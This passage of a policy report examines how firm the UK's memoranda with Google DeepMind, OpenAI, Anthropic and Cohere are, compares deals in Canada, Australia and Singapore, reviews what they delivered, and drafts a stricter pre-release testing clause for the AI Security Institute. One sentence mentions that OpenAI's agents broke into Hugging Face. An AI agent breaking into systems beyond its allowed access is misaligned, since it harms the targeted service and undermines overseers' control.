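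The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) has firmer wording. Google DeepMind will exchange information with AISI on subjects including signs of accelerating AI progress, and will give it "priority technical access" to its frontier models. British scientists will get priority access to four named research tools. Google LLC, DeepMind's parent in California, signed the memorandum, which is useful because the parent decides what to release. The memorandum has a fixed term of 36 months, ending around December 2028.

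"Priority technical access" is still a loose phrase, because it doesn't specify whom AISI has priority over, how many days of access it gets, whether the safeguards will be off or whether access comes before release. If Google gave AISI an ordinary customer account an hour before a launch, it could argue that it had complied. But Google would clearly break its promise if it refused access outright, whereas OpenAI could refuse to expand its partnership without breaking any promise.

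The table counts each separate activity in the three texts and leaves out general statements of aims. An undertaking is firm if the developer "will" do it, without a qualifier such as "may", "explore", "seek" or "identify".

| Firm undertakings out of all undertakings | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 of 1 (research with AISI) | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 (information, joint research and model access) |
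| Public services | 0 of 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Investment | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 (help to launch automated laboratories) |
| Research | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 (science tools and studies of AI in education) |
| Total | 1 of 6 | 0 of 11 | 6 of 11 |

By this count, seven of the 28 undertakings are firm, and four of those concern safety. None of the seven has a deadline, an amount of money or a minimum number of models. Splitting the long sentences differently would change the totals slightly.

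The government gave little on paper. Google DeepMind's memorandum creates no financial commitments, and taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for public contracts. This protects the government from complaints by rival bidders, but it also stops officials from using the memorandum to reward the company for keeping its promises or penalise it for breaking them. The other two texts leave future procurement decisions open.

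The companies got a minister's public endorsement and a reason to talk to many departments at once. Those contacts could be worth a lot to a company that wants government customers, even if it still has to bid for each contract.

### Agreements with Cohere, Australia and Singapore

The only firm and specific commitment in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) is that Cohere will give people on two government fellowship schemes access to its newest models and expert support. Cohere's work with AISI "may include exploring research collaborations", wording that does not commit the company to any.

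Canada's August 2025 memorandum on using Cohere's products is non-binding and came with no money (Hemmadi, 2025, *Ottawa will look at Cohere’s tools*). A spokesperson for the AI minister said it would include "discussions around potential future testing or evaluation" of Cohere's tools, which falls well short of an agreement to test them. Canada had also signed a partnership with the company on AI research and safety in June 2025, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*.

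Canada finalised its C$240 million for Cohere's computing power in a separate agreement in March (Government of Canada, 2025). By August, when the two sides set out in a memorandum how they would work together, Ottawa had already committed the funds that might have secured firmer terms. An auditor who read only the memorandum would conclude that Canada had given nothing.

Australia's memorandum with Anthropic is also a statement of intent without legal effect. Its firmest promise is that Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations for data centres, which don't cover model safety. In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, ministers Ayres and Charlton welcome the alignment of "any future" operations, so the promise may not matter until Anthropic builds or rents facilities in Australia. Anthropic also announced A$3 million in partnerships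 with Australian research institutions, an amount that doesn't appear in the memorandum.

Singapore, a middle power by this report's definition, has signed several such agreements. Its May 2026 agreement with OpenAI comes with a commitment of more than S$300 million, according to *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, a release from the country's digital ministry (MDDI). The aims are to develop uses for AI, train people and make the technology widely available. OpenAI was evidently willing to attach a figure to a memorandum when the subject was investment.

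Anthropic's October 2026 memorandum with Singapore puts more weight on safety. It includes exchanges with Singapore's safety institutions on testing standards and incident response (Telecompaper, *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt*). But Michael Sellitto, the company's regional policy head, said Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

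This is striking because Singapore has a lot that Anthropic values. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for the company in February 2026, and Singaporeans use Claude nearly six times as much as would be expected for the country's population. But GIC presumably invested to make money. Once it had paid, Singapore could no longer offer that investment in return for early testing.

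### What the UK memoranda have delivered

More than seven months after OpenAI's memorandum was signed, no trials of its technology had taken place in DSIT. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that the department admitted this in reply to a freedom of information request from Valliance, an AI consultancy. The memorandum hadn't promised any trials, and the answer doesn't cover AISI's tests of OpenAI's models. But ministers had presented the partnership as a way to bring AI into public services, and the lack of trials is evidence that it had done little of that in their own department. OpenAI also paused Stargate UK, an infrastructure project, in April 2026.

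Anthropic's memorandum produced the clearest result, even though its clause on public services was hedged. Anthropic calls an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, "one of the first major outcomes" of the work. The assistant will help people look for jobs and find training. Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* reports that the pilot was due to begin later in 2026.

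A separate chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, now runs on Claude models that the government gets through Amazon's cloud, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). It answers people's questions from official guidance, which is close to what the memorandum described. But any organisation can use Claude through Amazon's cloud, so the government could have built the chatbot without signing the memorandum.

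In his March answer, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that Google DeepMind would open its first automated research laboratory in the UK in 2026, which matches a clause in its memorandum. He also mentioned OpenAI's expansion in London. OpenAI didn't promise in its memorandum to expand its offices, so an auditor shouldn't count the expansion as something the agreement obtained.

AISI's access to models probably did not come from the memoranda. AISI was already working with Anthropic, and its rounds of testing with OpenAI began in May 2025, two months before OpenAI signed.

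In September 2026, the White House asked that American agencies test new models before AISI did. Anthropic then withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. This did not break their agreement, because Anthropic had agreed only to continue a research collaboration.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google, as recipients of the request. However, a US official described the request as the policy for "every new frontier model" and said the reason was that the companies were American, which is also true of Google. If Google gets such a request, it will have to choose between complying and keeping its promise of priority access, and only the US government can punish it for its choice.

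### The case for soft agreements

Supporters of soft agreements can argue that they are faster than legislation. Anthropic signed its memorandum seven months after the British government promised a law on powerful models in July 2024, and the law still doesn't exist. A soft agreement also leaves the government free to deal with other developers. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* notes that the UK could still accept an offer from Anthropic after signing with OpenAI. In a young industry, officials may not know which terms to demand, and a soft agreement lets both sides find out before they write a contract. The GOV.UK assistant is the best example, since an intention to explore led to a specific project within about a year.

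A second argument is that companies share more with a government they trust, and might guard their internal documents more closely if a regulator demanded them. But developers give AISI access mainly because they can use its findings. Good relations may also have encouraged Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to support a £100 million British biosecurity laboratory (Koopman, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*, October 2026), but the evidence for a connection is weak because none of the three memoranda mentions biosecurity.

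Close relations with developers can also create conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah calls this "a clear conflict of interest".

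The last argument is that an agreement opens a channel that both sides can use in a crisis. The record only modestly supports this. AISI's contacts at the companies may have helped it regain access to new models 17 days after September's launches, but they didn't prevent the gap. Anthropic's memorandum also didn't protect British customers from the June 2026 directive. In Australia, the government still described the AI Safety Institute that was supposed to exchange information with Anthropic as "currently being established" eight weeks after the signing.

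None of the UK memoranda requires a developer to report an incident, though such a channel would be most useful when one occurs. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Onwurah had to ask the AI minister what reporting requirements existed and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

A soft agreement is a reasonable way to start work on public services, where either side can leave with little loss and a contract can follow. It is much less suitable for safety commitments, because the government most needs a developer to keep its promise when the developer has a strong reason to break it.

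### Rewriting a vague clause

OpenAI's clause on AISI is a good one to redraft. At present the two sides' work "may include expanding the existing partnership". A checkable version could read:

> From 1 April 2027, OpenAI will give AISI every new model trained with more than 10^26 operations at least fifteen working days before any customer can use it, along with a version without safeguards and the documents that describe those safeguards. Before release, OpenAI will reply in writing to AISI's findings, listing the weaknesses it has fixed and its reasons for leaving any others. Within ten working days of each release, AISI will publish the dates on which it received the model and the reply, leaving out anything that could help an attacker. If another government's order prevents OpenAI from sharing a model, OpenAI will tell AISI within one working day, where the law allows, and supply the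 model as soon as the order ends. If OpenAI releases a model without meeting these terms, even because of such an order, no government department will start using that model until AISI has tested it.

The clause sets a start date and a deadline for each model, and defines which models OpenAI must hand over. AISI publishes the dates, so outsiders don't have to rely on the company's account. Departments can easily carry out the threat not to use a new model, because they don't yet depend on it. If this clause had been in force in September, they would have kept using OpenAI's old models for a few weeks before getting the new ones.

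The clause could work even in a memorandum without legal force, because the government controls both the publication and its own use of AI. The government should write the same testing rule into its contracts with every supplier of such models, so that it isn't accused of punishing one bidder. OpenAI has already accepted dates under the White House Accord, so it could hardly object that voluntary agreements never contain them.

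OpenAI will probably object most to the fifteen days. Officials could accept ten days for a minor update, or let AISI and the American agencies test at the same time. They should insist on publishing the dates. If AISI kept them private, Parliament would have to use freedom of information requests to find out whether OpenAI was complying.
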